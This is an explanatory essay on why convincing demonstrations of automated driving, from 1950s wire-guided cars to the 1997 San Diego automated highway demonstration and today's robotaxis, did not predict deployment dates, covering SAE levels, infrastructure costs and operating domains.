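# Why convincing demonstrations of automated driving did not predict when it would be deployed

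## What a demonstration shows and what deployment requires

In automated driving, hardware and software, rather than a person, continuously steer, brake and accelerate a car. Engineers have demonstrated working versions for about seventy years. In the 1950s General Motors and the electronics company RCA built prototypes that followed a steel cable buried in the road, as Weber recounts in *Where to?* (2014). In 1997 a consortium backed by the US government ran cars hands-off on a freeway in San Diego. By 2014 Google's test fleet had covered more than half a million miles.

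Each round of demonstrations brought forecasts of everyday use. Infostory's blog post *Self-Driving Cars Just Around the Corner* (2016) collects examples from 1958, 1969 and 2016. Supporters of the 1990s program thought computers could take over the steering wheel as early as 2015, according to a contemporary press article, *Get Ready to Take a Back Seat to a Circuit Board*. Smithsonian Magazine's *The National Automated Highway System That Almost Was* noted that in 2013 some people expected driverless cars to be mainstream within five years. The first driverless taxis opened to the public in 2020. As of July 2026, nobody sold a car that could drive itself everywhere a person could, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). The demonstrations worked, but the dates people drew from them were mostly wrong, some by decades.

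A demonstration is a staged or supervised showing that a system can do a task under conditions its makers chose. Deployment is regular service to ordinary users, with no staff member in the car ready to take over. The deployment lag is the time between the first convincing demonstration of a capability and its deployment at a stated scale. The scale must be stated because the length of the lag can vary greatly depending on which scale is used.

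Regulators use the word "deployment" more loosely. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the state's permits for automated cars, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as any operation on public roads outside an authorized testing program. That includes cars whose owner must sit behind the wheel and be ready to drive, so a company with a California "deployment permit" may have no driverless cars.

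### The steps between a staged run and general use

Between the first showing and wide use lie roughly six steps:

1. a single staged run;
2. repeated runs on public roads with a safety driver, a person in the car who watches the system and takes over when needed;
3. driverless runs without passengers;
4. paid driverless rides in one district;
5. driverless service in many cities;
6. cars sold to private owners.

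One example of a single staged run is the 2008 crossing of the San Francisco Bay Bridge by the Pribot, a modified Toyota Prius. Weber calls it a controlled street trial, and its stated goal was to fetch pizza. Such runs are usually meant to win support, and this one helped convince Google's founders that the technology was worth backing.

Most companies are at the stage of testing with a safety driver, and many stay there. California DMV (2026) listed 26 companies with permits for such testing on October 23, 2026. Test cars of all kinds drove more than nine million miles on the state's public roads in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). For years the best-known public measure of this testing was the number of disengagements, events in which the automation switches off and a person takes over because of a technical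 failure or some other concern. The DMV warns against using the counts to compare companies, and it does not require them for cars operating under a deployment permit, so they describe only the testing stage.

Removing the safety driver is a much bigger step than it appears from the permit categories. In December 2019, 65 companies could test in California with a driver aboard, and only Waymo, Google's sister company, could test without one (Streetsblog California, *DMV to Allow Testing of Autonomous Light-Duty Trucks on CA Roads*, 2019). When companies filed their mileage for 2024, 31 had permits to test with a driver, six to test without one and three to deploy (Movemnt, *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024*). These counts are a rough guide at best, because some permit holders, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Qualcomm, may never have meant to run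 a taxi service. Still, the number of companies that could test with a driver fell by about half over those five years, and only a handful got any further.

California now requires makers of light vehicles to test first with a safety driver and then without one before applying for commercial deployment, with 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That is not many miles compared with the industry's nine million a year. The safety case is probably more demanding. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The same rules let members of the public ride in a test car only if nobody pays.

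Companies do not always take the steps toward deployment in order, and they can reverse even what looks like the last one, sales to private owners. In June 2023 Mercedes-Benz became the first company with permission to sell or lease Californians a car with an automated driving system (California DMV, 2023). The system, Drive Pilot, let the driver look away from the road on certain highways. In January 2026 Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes had withdrawn it, at least for now. BMW is dropping its own eyes-off system from the 7 Series this year, and its head of research and development said in March that demand was too low for a profit (S&P Global, 2026).

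A "deployment date" is therefore almost meaningless without a definition of deployment. The first public driverless taxi service opened 12 years after the Pribot's bridge crossing and more than six decades after the cable-following cars of the 1950s. Eighteen years after the crossing, a car that can drive its owner anywhere unaided is still not available. A less demanding definition makes the lag very short. In 2014, anyone with $250,000 could buy the Navia, a driverless shuttle for closed sites with a top speed of 12 miles per hour, and driverless pods already carried passengers between Heathrow's Terminal 5 and its parking lot.

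The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has scored his own dated predictions every year since 2018, observes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that the meaning of "self-driving car" has also changed. It first meant a family car that nobody in the family had to drive, and it now means a taxi service. Someone who forecast the family car in 2013 can therefore feel vindicated by today's Waymo taxis. Brooks also distinguishes the speeds of new research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment, and thinks many people go wrong by assuming the three are alike.

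### Operating domain and the SAE levels

An automated driving system's operating domain is the places, speeds, weather and hours in which it is designed to drive. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE International, gives the example of a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Drive Pilot's domain in California was certain highways, by day, at up to 40 miles per hour, and it excluded construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. A company chooses its domain partly for technical reasons, though SAE International notes that revenue and risk management can also affect the choice.

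The same document also sorts driving systems into six levels of automation, according to which parts of the driving the person does and which the system does.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Dealing with a failure | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1 | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
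| 3 | System | System | A person who must respond to an alert | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A woman might commute from a suburban street, along a freeway, to an office in the city center. One morning, a crash might block part of the freeway.

A Level 2 system keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. The driver is responsible for spotting a crash scene, for example, because the system may not recognize it.

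On the freeway, a driver with a Level 3 system can read email on her phone. When the system reaches its limits, it sounds an alert and keeps driving for at least several seconds while she puts the phone down and takes the wheel. She does not have to watch the road, but she must stay awake, in the driver's seat and able to drive.

With a Level 4 freeway system, she can sleep. If the system cannot get past the crash, it stops the car safely without her. At the end of the freeway, it prompts her to take over for the city streets, and if she sleeps through the prompt, it stops the car somewhere safe. A Level 4 taxi would take her the whole way if its operating domain covered her home, her office and the morning's weather.

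At Level 5, the user is a passenger from door to door, on any road and in any conditions that an ordinary driver could manage. In a white-out blizzard, the car would pull over and wait, as a sensible driver would.

A Level 4 taxi may still depend on remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere advise a driverless car that has requested help, without driving it continuously. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and an assistant looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and clears the car to continue. The system does all the driving, so its level does not change, but the company running the taxis still has to pay the assistants.

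A system at a higher level is not always harder to build, because difficulty also depends on the domain in which the system operates. Driverless shuttles at airports have operated at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind physical barriers. A Level 3 system for open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build. A claim about a car means little unless it states both the level and the domain.

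A bystander cannot see the level either. On a clear stretch of freeway, the wheel turns with nobody touching it in all four of the commuter's cars. The cars differ in who has to act when something goes wrong, so a smooth run doesn't show the difference. SAE International says that no practical test or set of tests can establish a system's level, so the manufacturer assigns it according to what the system is designed to do. A prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even with a safety driver ready to brake. An uneventful demonstration is therefore decent evidence that a car can steer but weak evidence that it can operate without a person.

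### What a demonstrator can choose

The people who stage a demonstration choose the route and can drive it beforehand as often as necessary. If it rains, they can postpone the event until a dry day. They can also choose the traffic, as in the 2007 Urban Challenge, a US defense agency's contest for driverless vehicles that took place in a mock city. They can assign several engineers to one car, and they decide how many attempts to make and which of them the public sees.

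A failure rate that rarely spoils a demonstration can cause many failures a day in a deployed fleet. Suppose a car needs help from a person once every 100 miles on average. It will complete a five-mile route without help about 95 times in 100, and at least one clean run in two tries is almost certain. But a fleet of 200 such cars, each carrying customers 100 miles a day, will need help about 200 times a day.

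Early driverless testing still takes place under many of the favorable conditions of a demonstration. WeRide, a developer of automated vehicles, received a permit to test two driverless cars in San Jose on specified streets with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour, only on weekdays in daytime and never in heavy fog or rain, according to Paso Robles Daily News' *DMV authorizes WeRide to test driverless vehicles in San Jose*. A taxi service can limit its domain in the same way, but within those limits it has to handle whatever conditions arise each day.

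On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out the traffic lights over large parts of San Francisco. Waymo's software correctly treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks staff to confirm the decision. Waymo says this procedure had worked well in smaller outages. That Saturday its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them. Brooks describes busy intersections blocked by stationary Waymos, and the company suspended service in the area.

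A single car at a dark traffic signal, with an engineer on the line, would have passed this test easily. The failure occurred because hundreds of cars needed the same few people at once, which a demonstration with one car could not have revealed. Smaller problems of this sort come up daily. Brooks reports that Waymo pays gig workers around $20 to close a door that a passenger has left open. This problem does not come up when the passengers are invited guests.

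A company can restrict where and when its system drives until little can go wrong, but then the product is less useful to buyers. This seems to have happened with eyes-off driving in private cars. Buyers paid €6,000 to €7,000 to use it on German motorways. A short drive on a sunny motorway would have shown the system at its best, but S&P Global found that its limited usefulness and regular deactivation fell short of what customers expected.

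There are four main possible reasons why the later steps took so long. Cost allocation concerns who pays for the equipment, in the road or in the car, and for the staff who support it. Liability concerns who is responsible for a crash when nobody was driving. Edge cases are rare situations that a system's designers did not foresee or test enough. Standards here include the permits that a service needs and the rules for vehicle design, many of which assume a driver with a steering wheel and pedals.

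## Wire-guided cars and the cost of equipping roads, 1939–1980

People asked who would pay for automated driving before anyone had built a car that could do it. At the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors (GM) showed Futurama, a scale model of an American landscape as it might look in 1960. The model covered 35,738 square feet, by Weber's account, and visitors rode above it in moving chairs while a narrator described the view. The model's motorways had seven lanes, with separate lanes for 50, 75 and 100 miles per hour.

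In the narration that FHWA, the US Federal Highway Administration, quotes in a history of transport predictions, the model's cars still have drivers. Experts in a control tower advise the drivers by radio when they may change lanes. Later accounts, such as Bunk's *The 100-Year History of Self-Driving Vehicles*, call the cars self-driving. In *Magic Motorways* (1940), the exhibit's designer, Norman Bel Geddes, proposed taking control away from drivers, who he thought had not improved since 1910. He suggested using either a radio beam from stations along the highway or an electrical conductor in the road surface.

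The federal Bureau of Public Roads was not persuaded. In 1939 it sent Congress its own plan, *Toll Roads and Free Roads*, the first description of what became the Interstate Highway System. The bureau's chief, Thomas MacDonald, believed that money would always be limited and that highway officials had to spend it on current needs. His position was reasonable, since nobody could yet demonstrate a car that followed a wire.

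### From a laboratory floor to full-size cars

RCA built the working hardware. In 1953 a team under Vladimir Zworykin used wires on a laboratory floor in Princeton, New Jersey, to guide a miniature car. A traffic engineer in Nebraska noticed a magazine article about it, and in 1954 the state began burying test coils in its highways. When the state built a new intersection outside Lincoln, it laid the wiring along with the pavement.

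The public demonstration there took place on October 10, 1957, in front of nearly 100 highway officials, carmakers' representatives and reporters. Zworykin and Flory's *Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway* gives the length of the equipped road as 300 feet. RCA's magazine gave it as 400 feet in a January 1958 article, which Mechanix Illustrated's *Electronic Highway of the Future* reprints. A car at 60 miles per hour covers either distance in less than five seconds.

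The car did not steer itself that day. According to RCA's article, the steering signal moved the needle of a meter, and lights and a buzzer took the place of automatic brakes. A modern introduction to the same article describes the cars as using the wires to drive in a straight line, an example of how later accounts can exaggerate a demonstration. RCA and Nebraska had shown that a road could detect cars and that a car could detect its position in a lane.

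Full-size cars that steered themselves soon followed. General Motors' *Automated Highway System Demo '97* (1997) dates the company's guide-wire demonstration to 1958. By 1960 RCA was giving reporters rides in cars that steered and braked automatically on a track at Princeton. During the Kennedy administration, Brown, RCA's vice-president for research and engineering, wrote in *Comments on an Electronic Highway* that the track could control equipped cars even with ordinary cars in the same lane.

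In Britain, the government's Road Research Laboratory converted a Citroën DS19 for automatic guidance. According to the Science Museum's *Citroen type DS19 automatically guided motor car*, the laboratory chose this car because it already had high-pressure hydraulics for its steering, brakes and gears. The press report *Test Of Robot Car* describes Hugh Cardew, an officer at the laboratory, reading a newspaper as the car steered itself around a three-mile figure eight with "only a slight weave".

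### How the guide wire and the detectors worked

The car steered by following a guide wire under the middle of the lane. An alternating current in the wire produced a magnetic field that weakened with distance. The field induced a small voltage in each of two coils, one on each side of the front of the car, and a circuit subtracted one voltage from the other. When the car was centered, the voltages canceled. If it drifted to the right, the left coil moved closer to the wire and the right coil moved away. The difference between their voltages then operated the power steering, which turned the car back until they canceled again.

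The strength of the field, B, around a long straight cable is

B = μ₀I / 2πr

where I is the current, r is the distance from the cable and μ₀ is a physical constant. The cable for a British test bus carried 150 milliamps at 5,000 cycles per second, according to Rodwell, in *Driverless bus nears reality*. Half a meter away, that current gives a field about a thousandth as strong as the Earth's. A receiver can still pick it out because it alternates at a known frequency. Suppose the coils sit two feet on either side of the car's center line, and ignore their height above the road. A drift of six inches puts one coil 18 inches from the cable and the other 30 inches away, so one signal becomes about 1.7 times as strong as the other. That is an easy difference to measure.

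Keeping a safe distance from the car ahead took much more equipment, most of it in the road:

1. Wire loops, each about six feet by twenty, lie under the lane one after another.
2. The metal of a passing car changes a loop's inductance, the property by which it resists changes in current, and a circuit at the roadside detects the change.
3. The circuit switches on an antenna that runs back under the pavement behind the loop, and keeps it on for a moment after the car has gone. The car therefore trails a radio signal, which Zworykin and Flory called a "flying tail".
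4. A receiver in the next car picks up the signal if that car gets too close. In a partial system it sounds a buzzer, and in a complete one it works the accelerator and the brakes.

The car in front needed no equipment at all. Highway staff could also lengthen the tail to suit traffic and road conditions.

The same physics limits the design. A guide wire marks the middle of a lane whether or not the lane is clear. A loop responds to large pieces of metal, so it would register a stalled truck but not a pedestrian, a deer or a fallen tree. Neither device measures ice on the road or the condition of a car's brakes, and the safe distance depends on both. In a discussion printed with Zworykin and Flory's paper, John O'Maha, a civil engineer at the State University of Iowa, wanted research on braking under all operating conditions. He also suspected that cars might need a rail or groove as well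 as a wire.

Faults were also a problem because this design treats a missing signal as a clear road. The car behind cannot distinguish a dead detector from an empty lane. Infostory quotes a reporter who encountered this problem at Princeton in 1960. His car sped around the track toward a stationary one until the demonstrator braked with his foot. The demonstrator said afterward that he had probably forgotten to flip a switch.

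The Nebraska detectors did well at the simpler job of counting vehicles. Over 101 days of winter weather, one installation counted 41,039 vehicles, within about 3 percent of the total from an ordinary hose-type counter, even though a badly balanced circuit had cut its sensitivity by more than half. That accuracy is good enough for a traffic survey but would be far too low for controlling brakes, although the repaired circuit presumably did better.

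Changing lanes was harder still, because a car that leaves one cable has to find another. RCA's 1958 article described cars that would pass obstructions automatically, but according to Classic & Sports Car's *Self-driving Citroën DS*, the British laboratory never perfected lane-changing.

### What the companies said about dates

GM set Futurama in 1960, but in the exhibit's text, which Weber quotes, it called the scene "a vision, an artistic conception" that might change a good deal before becoming reality. In its 1958 article, RCA said that roadside warning lights could come immediately and put automatic steering and braking in the "final stages", without giving a year. Infostory reproduces a later summary in which RCA expected all highway driving to be automatic within a decade or two. That forecast does not appear in the 1958 article, so it may be a later writer's interpretation of RCA's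 outlook.

The engineers' technical papers were more cautious than the publicity. Zworykin and Flory called complete automatic control "obviously something for the future". Brown said he was not proposing to adopt full automation immediately. He wanted a test road with five miles of equipped highway, where trials could begin about a year after approval.

The press published firmer dates. Gizmodo's *Closer Than We Think! Magic Beam Highway* reproduces a 1961 item that said a 100-mile test route might open by 1964 and major systems by 1975, citing unspecified "Washington reports".

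In 1969, Lawrence Hafstad, GM's vice-president for research, told *National Geographic* that automated highways were "technically feasible today", but that everyone would have to agree on which system to use before anyone installed the first mile. Twelve years after the Lincoln demonstration, no one had installed it. The engineers had been roughly right about what their equipment could do. Brown had already written that complete control could go into any highway and any vehicle "today", but that "the economic problems of justification and growth" would keep it from spreading quickly.

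### The price of a lane-mile

Museums and histories tend to briefly cite cost as the reason wire-guided cars were not deployed. RCA's system was too expensive for practical use, according to The Henry Ford's *Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway*. Bunk puts the cost at up to $200,000 per lane-mile, which might have added more than 40 percent to the cost of building the Interstates.

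Bunk names no source for the price, but it probably goes back to *The electronic highway* by Fenton and Olson (1969), two engineers at Ohio State University. They estimated that the computers and sensors in the road would cost $20,000 to $200,000 per lane-mile, depending on the design and on future technology, and that the equipment in each car would cost several hundred dollars. Bunk's figure matches the top of that range, which is ten times the bottom.

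The Interstate program covered 42,500 miles in 1969, according to the figure FHWA quotes. Equipping one lane in each direction would mean 85,000 lane-miles, which at $200,000 each would cost $17 billion. That is 40 percent of $42.5 billion, so Bunk's "more than 40 percent" implies a construction cost slightly below $42.5 billion. The table uses $42.5 billion throughout, and a lower estimate would raise every percentage.

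| Price per lane-mile | One lane each way | Share of construction cost | Two lanes each way | Share of construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1.7 billion | 4% | $3.4 billion | 8% |
| $200,000 | $17 billion | 40% | $34 billion | 80% |

At the low price, automation would add modestly to the cost of a very large project, and Brown expected the equipment to be "a small portion" of the cost of a roadway. At the high price, it would amount to a second national program. Nobody had equipped enough road to know which price was more accurate, and Brown's test road would have helped to find out. Its main section was ten lane-miles, which would have cost between $200,000 and $2 million to equip at Fenton and Olson's prices.

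The wire itself was cheap. Commercial Motor's *A step nearer for dual mode buses* reported in 1974 that the British laboratory could lay its control cable for less than £1 a meter. That is less than about £1,600 a mile, or $4,000 at the exchange rate of the time, which is well below the bottom of the American range. Most of the American estimate must therefore have been for detection, communication and computing.

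The 40 percent also leaves out maintenance and the cost of equipping the cars. Zworykin and Flory wrote about converting tens of millions of vehicles. If 50 million owners had each spent $300, the total would have been $15 billion, nearly as much as the road equipment at its most expensive.

### Why neither side moved first

Equipped lanes and equipped cars are useless without each other. At the upper price, equipping one lane each way on a 100-mile highway would cost $40 million. If 1,000 local cars could use the lanes, that would be $40,000 per car, far more than a car cost. If 100,000 could, it would be $400 per car, about what each owner would pay for the onboard equipment. A sensible highway department would therefore wait until many cars were equipped. But a sensible buyer would not spend several hundred dollars on a receiver that worked on no nearby road, and carmakers had little reason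 to build equipped cars while buyers were waiting. Cheaper electronics would have eased the problem without removing it, because even at the lower price the highway department would spend $4,000 per car for the first 1,000 cars.

Choosing a system too early was also risky. Fenton and Olson counted 1,296 possible automated systems, and a state that equipped its lanes for one might find that American carmakers had built cars for another.

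RCA's engineers understood most of this, so they designed the system to be useful at every stage and to let equipped cars mix with ordinary ones. The first stage was a string of roadside lights that switched on behind each passing car to warn drivers in fog. It required no equipment in the car, and RCA had the New Jersey Turnpike in mind as a customer, because fog there had caused pile-ups of as many as thirty cars. Dashboard warnings would come next, and automatic control last.

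The plan's weakness is that, in mixed traffic, the largest benefit comes only after most of the spending. Fenton and Olson reported estimates that automation could raise a lane's capacity by up to 800 percent, but a gain that large requires nearly every car in the lane to be automated. Closing a lane to ordinary cars would bring the gain sooner, but it would also take the lane away from the drivers who had paid for it, and state officials still objected to that in the 1990s. The early stages also weaken the case for the later ones, because a driver who is warned about a stopped car already has part of the safety benefit.

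One component of the system, the detector, came into wide use. In the summer of 1957 Nebraska used four of the detectors to run the traffic signal at the Lincoln intersection, and wire loops in the pavement are now common at traffic lights. A highway department owns both the loop and the signal, so it can install them without waiting for anyone else to buy equipment.

### Fuel tax, tolls or car buyers

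A fuel tax, unlike either alternative, could have raised the money before the first equipped car existed. Spread over 50 million vehicles, $17 billion comes to $340 each. But at first, almost everyone paying the tax would have been paying for a lane they could not use, and the money would have come out of the same budget as ordinary roads. MacDonald had raised this objection in 1939, and building working prototypes did not resolve it.

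The benefits might have been large enough to justify the tax. According to The Engineer, Leslie Flory of RCA told an audience in 1960 that accidents cost the United States as much as all the fuel its cars burned. If he was right, even a modest reduction in crashes would have saved a great deal of money. But the savings would have been spread thinly among drivers and insurers, while highway departments paid the bill. Brown noticed that the public worried less about roughly 40,000 road deaths a year than about a far smaller number of airplane deaths. He suggested treating safety as a "plus" on top of the economic case, which left the best argument for the system out of the calculation.

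Tolls would have charged only the people who used the lane. If a turnpike authority borrowed the $40 million for the 100-mile highway at 5 percent and charged equipped cars an extra cent a mile, it would need about 5,500 full-length trips a day by those cars to cover the interest alone, or 550 at the lower price, but there would be almost none on opening day. A turnpike authority was still probably the most promising customer, because it both owned the road and controlled its entrances. A national toll system would have been harder to get approved. The Senate had rejected an $8 billion network of toll highways in 1938, according to Invention & Technology's *The Rise Of The Interstates*.

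Car buyers could reasonably pay for the equipment in their own cars, but not for the lanes as well, which would have cost the first million buyers $17,000 each. They may not have wanted automated cars much either. Bunk describes lackluster demand and an industry that was doing very well selling powerful cars that people enjoyed driving. Robotaxi companies later avoided the dispute over who should pay by putting all the driving equipment in the car and paying for everything themselves.

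Of the three, only the fuel tax could plausibly have paid for the first lanes, but a government would have had to commit itself before anyone had measured the benefit.

### Research until 1980

RCA and GM worked on the electronic highway for more than a decade before turning to more profitable projects, according to the introduction in Mechanix Illustrated. GM kept some interest, and universities and government laboratories continued the engineering.

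The longest American program ran at Ohio State from 1964 to 1980 (Fenton and Mayhan, 1991, *Automated highway studies at the Ohio State University*). Robert Fenton said in Aftermarket Business World's *Technology Newsmaker Q&A Robert Fenton* (2018) that his team steered cars along a buried wire at up to 85 miles per hour. They began on a rural road, but other people were driving on it, so they moved to new highways that had not yet opened. When those ran short, they asked Ohio's governor, James Rhodes, for a test center costing no more than $3 million. Rhodes told them they were thinking too small, and the state raised $32 million through a bond issue.

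Money was evidently available for testing but not for putting wire in public roads. Fenton says this was because his sponsors at the Federal Highway Administration did not want the expense and maintenance of a buried cable. The team also tried steering by radar signals bounced off the guard rail, but this too needed the road owner's cooperation. The equipment kept improving. In *Fundamental Studies in Automatic Vehicle Control*, Fenton, Mayhan and colleagues reported small position errors and a comfortable ride over a wide range of conditions, and successful field tests of microprocessor-based steering and speed controllers.

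The British work moved from cars to buses. *The automatic steering of vehicles* (Cardew, 1970) described the Citroën work as a feasibility study of automatic control. By 1974 Cardew's laboratory had a full-size single-decker bus that followed a cable, which also carried its speed commands. Converting a bus would cost less than £1,000. Rodwell thought such vehicles were reaching the final stages of development, yet *Commercial Motor* could name only one likely British use, in Runcorn, which had the country's first reserved busway.

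Runcorn suited the technology because the track was already separate and the buses ran on fixed routes. With the track and buses under common control, nobody would have had to equip one without knowing whether the other would be equipped. It is less clear why the British work stopped than why the Ohio work did. Possible reasons are that lane-changing was still unsolved, which mattered for motorways, and that a single likely site was a very small market.

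In the late 1970s, GM resumed work on automated highways with money from the US Department of Transportation. Its engineers looked for the best fully automated highway system that the country could deploy before the end of the century. In *Systems Studies of Automated Highway Systems*, Bender, Boldig and colleagues (1981) examined deployment between 1990 and 2000 and looked for ways to cut the cost, including changes to the political and economic assumptions as well as the engineering. Federal funding had stopped in 1980, according to the Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), which does not give a reason. Bender (1991) summarized the work in *An overview of systems studies of automated highway systems* and still recommended a system and a plan for deploying it. That same year, Congress told the department to develop a prototype.

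## The US automated highway program and its 1997 demonstration

In the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991, Congress ordered the Secretary of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway, a road or lane on which equipment steers the cars and controls the distance between them. The goal was to have the "first fully automated roadway or an automated test track" running by 1997, with equipment that would fit both existing and new cars. Congress did not define "fully automated" or tell the Department of Transportation how to do the research.

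The department interpreted the deadline as a call for a public demonstration. It also set itself the larger task of choosing one national design and testing a prototype by 2002, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Review of the National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998). Hafstad of GM had thought in 1969 that agreement on one system was necessary, and the department now meant to arrange it. Under its 1992 plan, carmakers and highway agencies would deploy the chosen design late in the following decade.

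In preliminary studies in 1993 and 1994, contractors found no insurmountable institutional or social barriers. They estimated that automation could prevent between 26 and 85 percent of crashes on urban Interstates, a range too wide to guide many decisions. Marcia Lowe of the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, wrote in a December 1993 *Washington Post* article, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, that smart cars and highways might worsen the problems they were supposed to solve. She was astonished by the lack of organized opposition.

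### Nine members and one design

The department wanted the organizations that would build and run the system to choose its design. Two teams applied, and the department picked the one led by General Motors, largely because that team had a range of prominent members. The team, called the National Automated Highway System Consortium, began work in October 1994. Its nine core members were General Motors, the electronics companies Delco and Hughes, the engineering companies Bechtel and Parsons Brinckerhoff, the defense contractor Lockheed Martin, California's transportation department, Carnegie Mellon University, and PATH, a research program at the University of California, Berkeley.

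The federal government budgeted about $20 million a year for seven years, and the consortium's members were to cover at least 20 percent of the costs. The department required the consortium to compare designs objectively, run a public relations program to build enthusiasm for automated highways, and make its main decisions by consensus. By 1997 more than 125 other organizations had joined as associates.

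The consortium had less than three years to prepare the demonstration. Thorpe, Jochem and Pomerleau (1997), in *Automated Highways And The Free Agent Demonstration*, complain that Congress did not fund the research until 1995 but the department still wanted the demonstration in 1997.

### Seven scenarios on Interstate 15

The demonstration opened on August 7, 1997, on 7.6 miles of carpool lanes on Interstate 15, north of San Diego. It involved 26 vehicles, 21 of them automated. Thorpe and his co-authors, who led Carnegie Mellon's part, list seven scenarios in the demonstration.

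| Scenario | Led by | Main sensors or markers | What it showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | UC Berkeley | Magnets, radar and radio | Eight cars driving close together |
| Free agents | Carnegie Mellon | Cameras, radar and lasers | Cars and buses changing lanes and avoiding obstacles |
| Evolutionary | Toyota | Cameras and other onboard sensors | Driver warnings, building up to automated driving |
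| Control transition | Honda | Cameras and magnets | Driving with both kinds of guidance |
| Alternative technology | Ohio State | Radar-reflective tape | Two cars passing each other |
| Infrastructure diagnostic | Lockheed Martin | Magnets | A vehicle that checked the accuracy of the magnets |
| Heavy truck | Eaton Vorad | Radar | Smart cruise control and driver warnings |

A platoon is a string of automated cars traveling close together under coordinated control. Berkeley's consisted of eight Buick LeSabres, which steered by magnets buried four to five feet apart along the center of the lane. Sensors under the bumpers measured each magnet's field, a computer worked out how far the car was from the center, and a motor turned the steering column. Errors stayed under three inches, according to California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways*. Unlike a guide wire, the magnets needed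 no current. Engineers could also encode warnings of coming curves by choosing whether each magnet's north or south pole faced up.

Each car measured the gap to the car in front by radar. Fifty times a second, it also received the speed and acceleration of that car and of the platoon's leader by radio, so it could begin braking before the gap had visibly changed. The cars stayed 6.5 meters apart at every speed, and when cruising they held that gap to within about 10 centimeters. During the run, the second car sent a request to leave the platoon. The other cars opened a space, and it moved into the next lane, then rejoined at the back about a mile later.

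Tailgating at highway speed sounds reckless, but the engineers had a reason for it. If one car brakes harder than the car behind, the speed at which they collide is roughly

v = √(2ad)

where a is the difference in their braking and d is the gap between them. Suppose the difference is 3 meters per second squared. With a gap of 20 meters, the cars hit at about 25 miles per hour. At 6.5 meters they hit at 14, and at 2 meters, which the Berkeley team hoped to reach, at about 8. A short gap leaves no time for a large difference in speed to build up. But it also makes a collision more likely. The consortium's own models found that at most traffic levels, platooned cars collided more often than cooperating cars at wider spacing, though less often at high speed.

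Thorpe and colleagues explain that drivers would react too slowly to handle an emergency at the short gaps between cars in a platoon, so the design locks them out until the car has left the platoon. In the demonstration, however, the system would have told the driver to intervene if the car's brakes or steering had failed. A deployed platoon would have needed some other backup for these failures.

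Carnegie Mellon's vision system had steered a minivan across the country in 1995 while people worked the pedals. In San Diego the university ran two sedans, a minivan and two city buses, each using a camera to find the lane. Software converted each image into a view from above and looked for the curve that best fitted the features running along the road. It could use pavement joints and the edge of the shoulder as well as lane markings, so the road needed no new equipment.

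On a typical run, one of the sedans passed the buses at 55 miles per hour. Its rear sensor then detected the minivan coming up at 65, and the sedan moved right to let it by. Next, its radar detected an orange plastic barrel in the lane. The sedan steered around the barrel and radioed the barrel's position to the vehicles behind, which changed lanes before their own sensors detected it. Finally, the sedan stopped for obstacles that completely blocked its lane.

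The team had arranged much of this in advance. They designed the scenario to make the scheduled lane changes easy. Simulated traffic in the next lane kept the car from going around the last obstacles, and a simulated traffic center gave the command to speed up. A safety driver in each vehicle could overpower the steering motor by hand.

### What the site kept out

The site lacked most of the hazards of an ordinary freeway. Concrete barriers separated the lanes from other traffic, and Government Technology describes the stretch as closed to midday traffic, so no outside driver could cut in front of a test car. There were no ramps along the way, so no one had to merge. The whole platoon started from a standstill and stopped together at the end.

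The Berkeley cars had no obstacle detection. Their designers planned to keep objects off the road with barriers and inspections of vehicles' loads. Carnegie Mellon's cars did detect obstacles, but a barrel placed in the lane by the team is an easier test than a ladder falling off a truck. Laser Focus World's *Cars drive themselves at automated highway demo* joked that none of the sensors could identify a hitchhiker. The technology could in fact locate an object but not recognize what it was.

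The vehicles worked in weather that ranged from 100-degree heat to a little rain. *Futurama Realized* (Roads & Bridges, 2000), an editor's account of the rides, describes them as flawless and reports that the only high-tech failure was the air conditioner in the press trailer.

More than 1,300 people rode on the freeway during the event, and about as many took short rides on a separate track. Barbara Boxer, a US senator from California, rode at up to 35 miles per hour on a half-mile course and said she felt as if she were at the Indy 500, according to ScienceBlog (1997). The Federal Highway Administration's *Research & Technology Transporter* (1997) called the demonstration "a complete success".

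The 1997 demonstration was a success, but its lack of crashes was poor evidence of safety. Thorpe and colleagues count about 8,000 automated miles, including rehearsals, while the Federal Highway Administration gives nearly 20,000 kilometers, or about 12,000 miles. *Government Technology* contrasted the lack of crashes with the 6.5 million accidents in the United States each year. But Americans had those accidents over more than two trillion miles of driving, or roughly one per 360,000 miles, so ordinary drivers would very probably have covered the demonstration's distance without a crash too.

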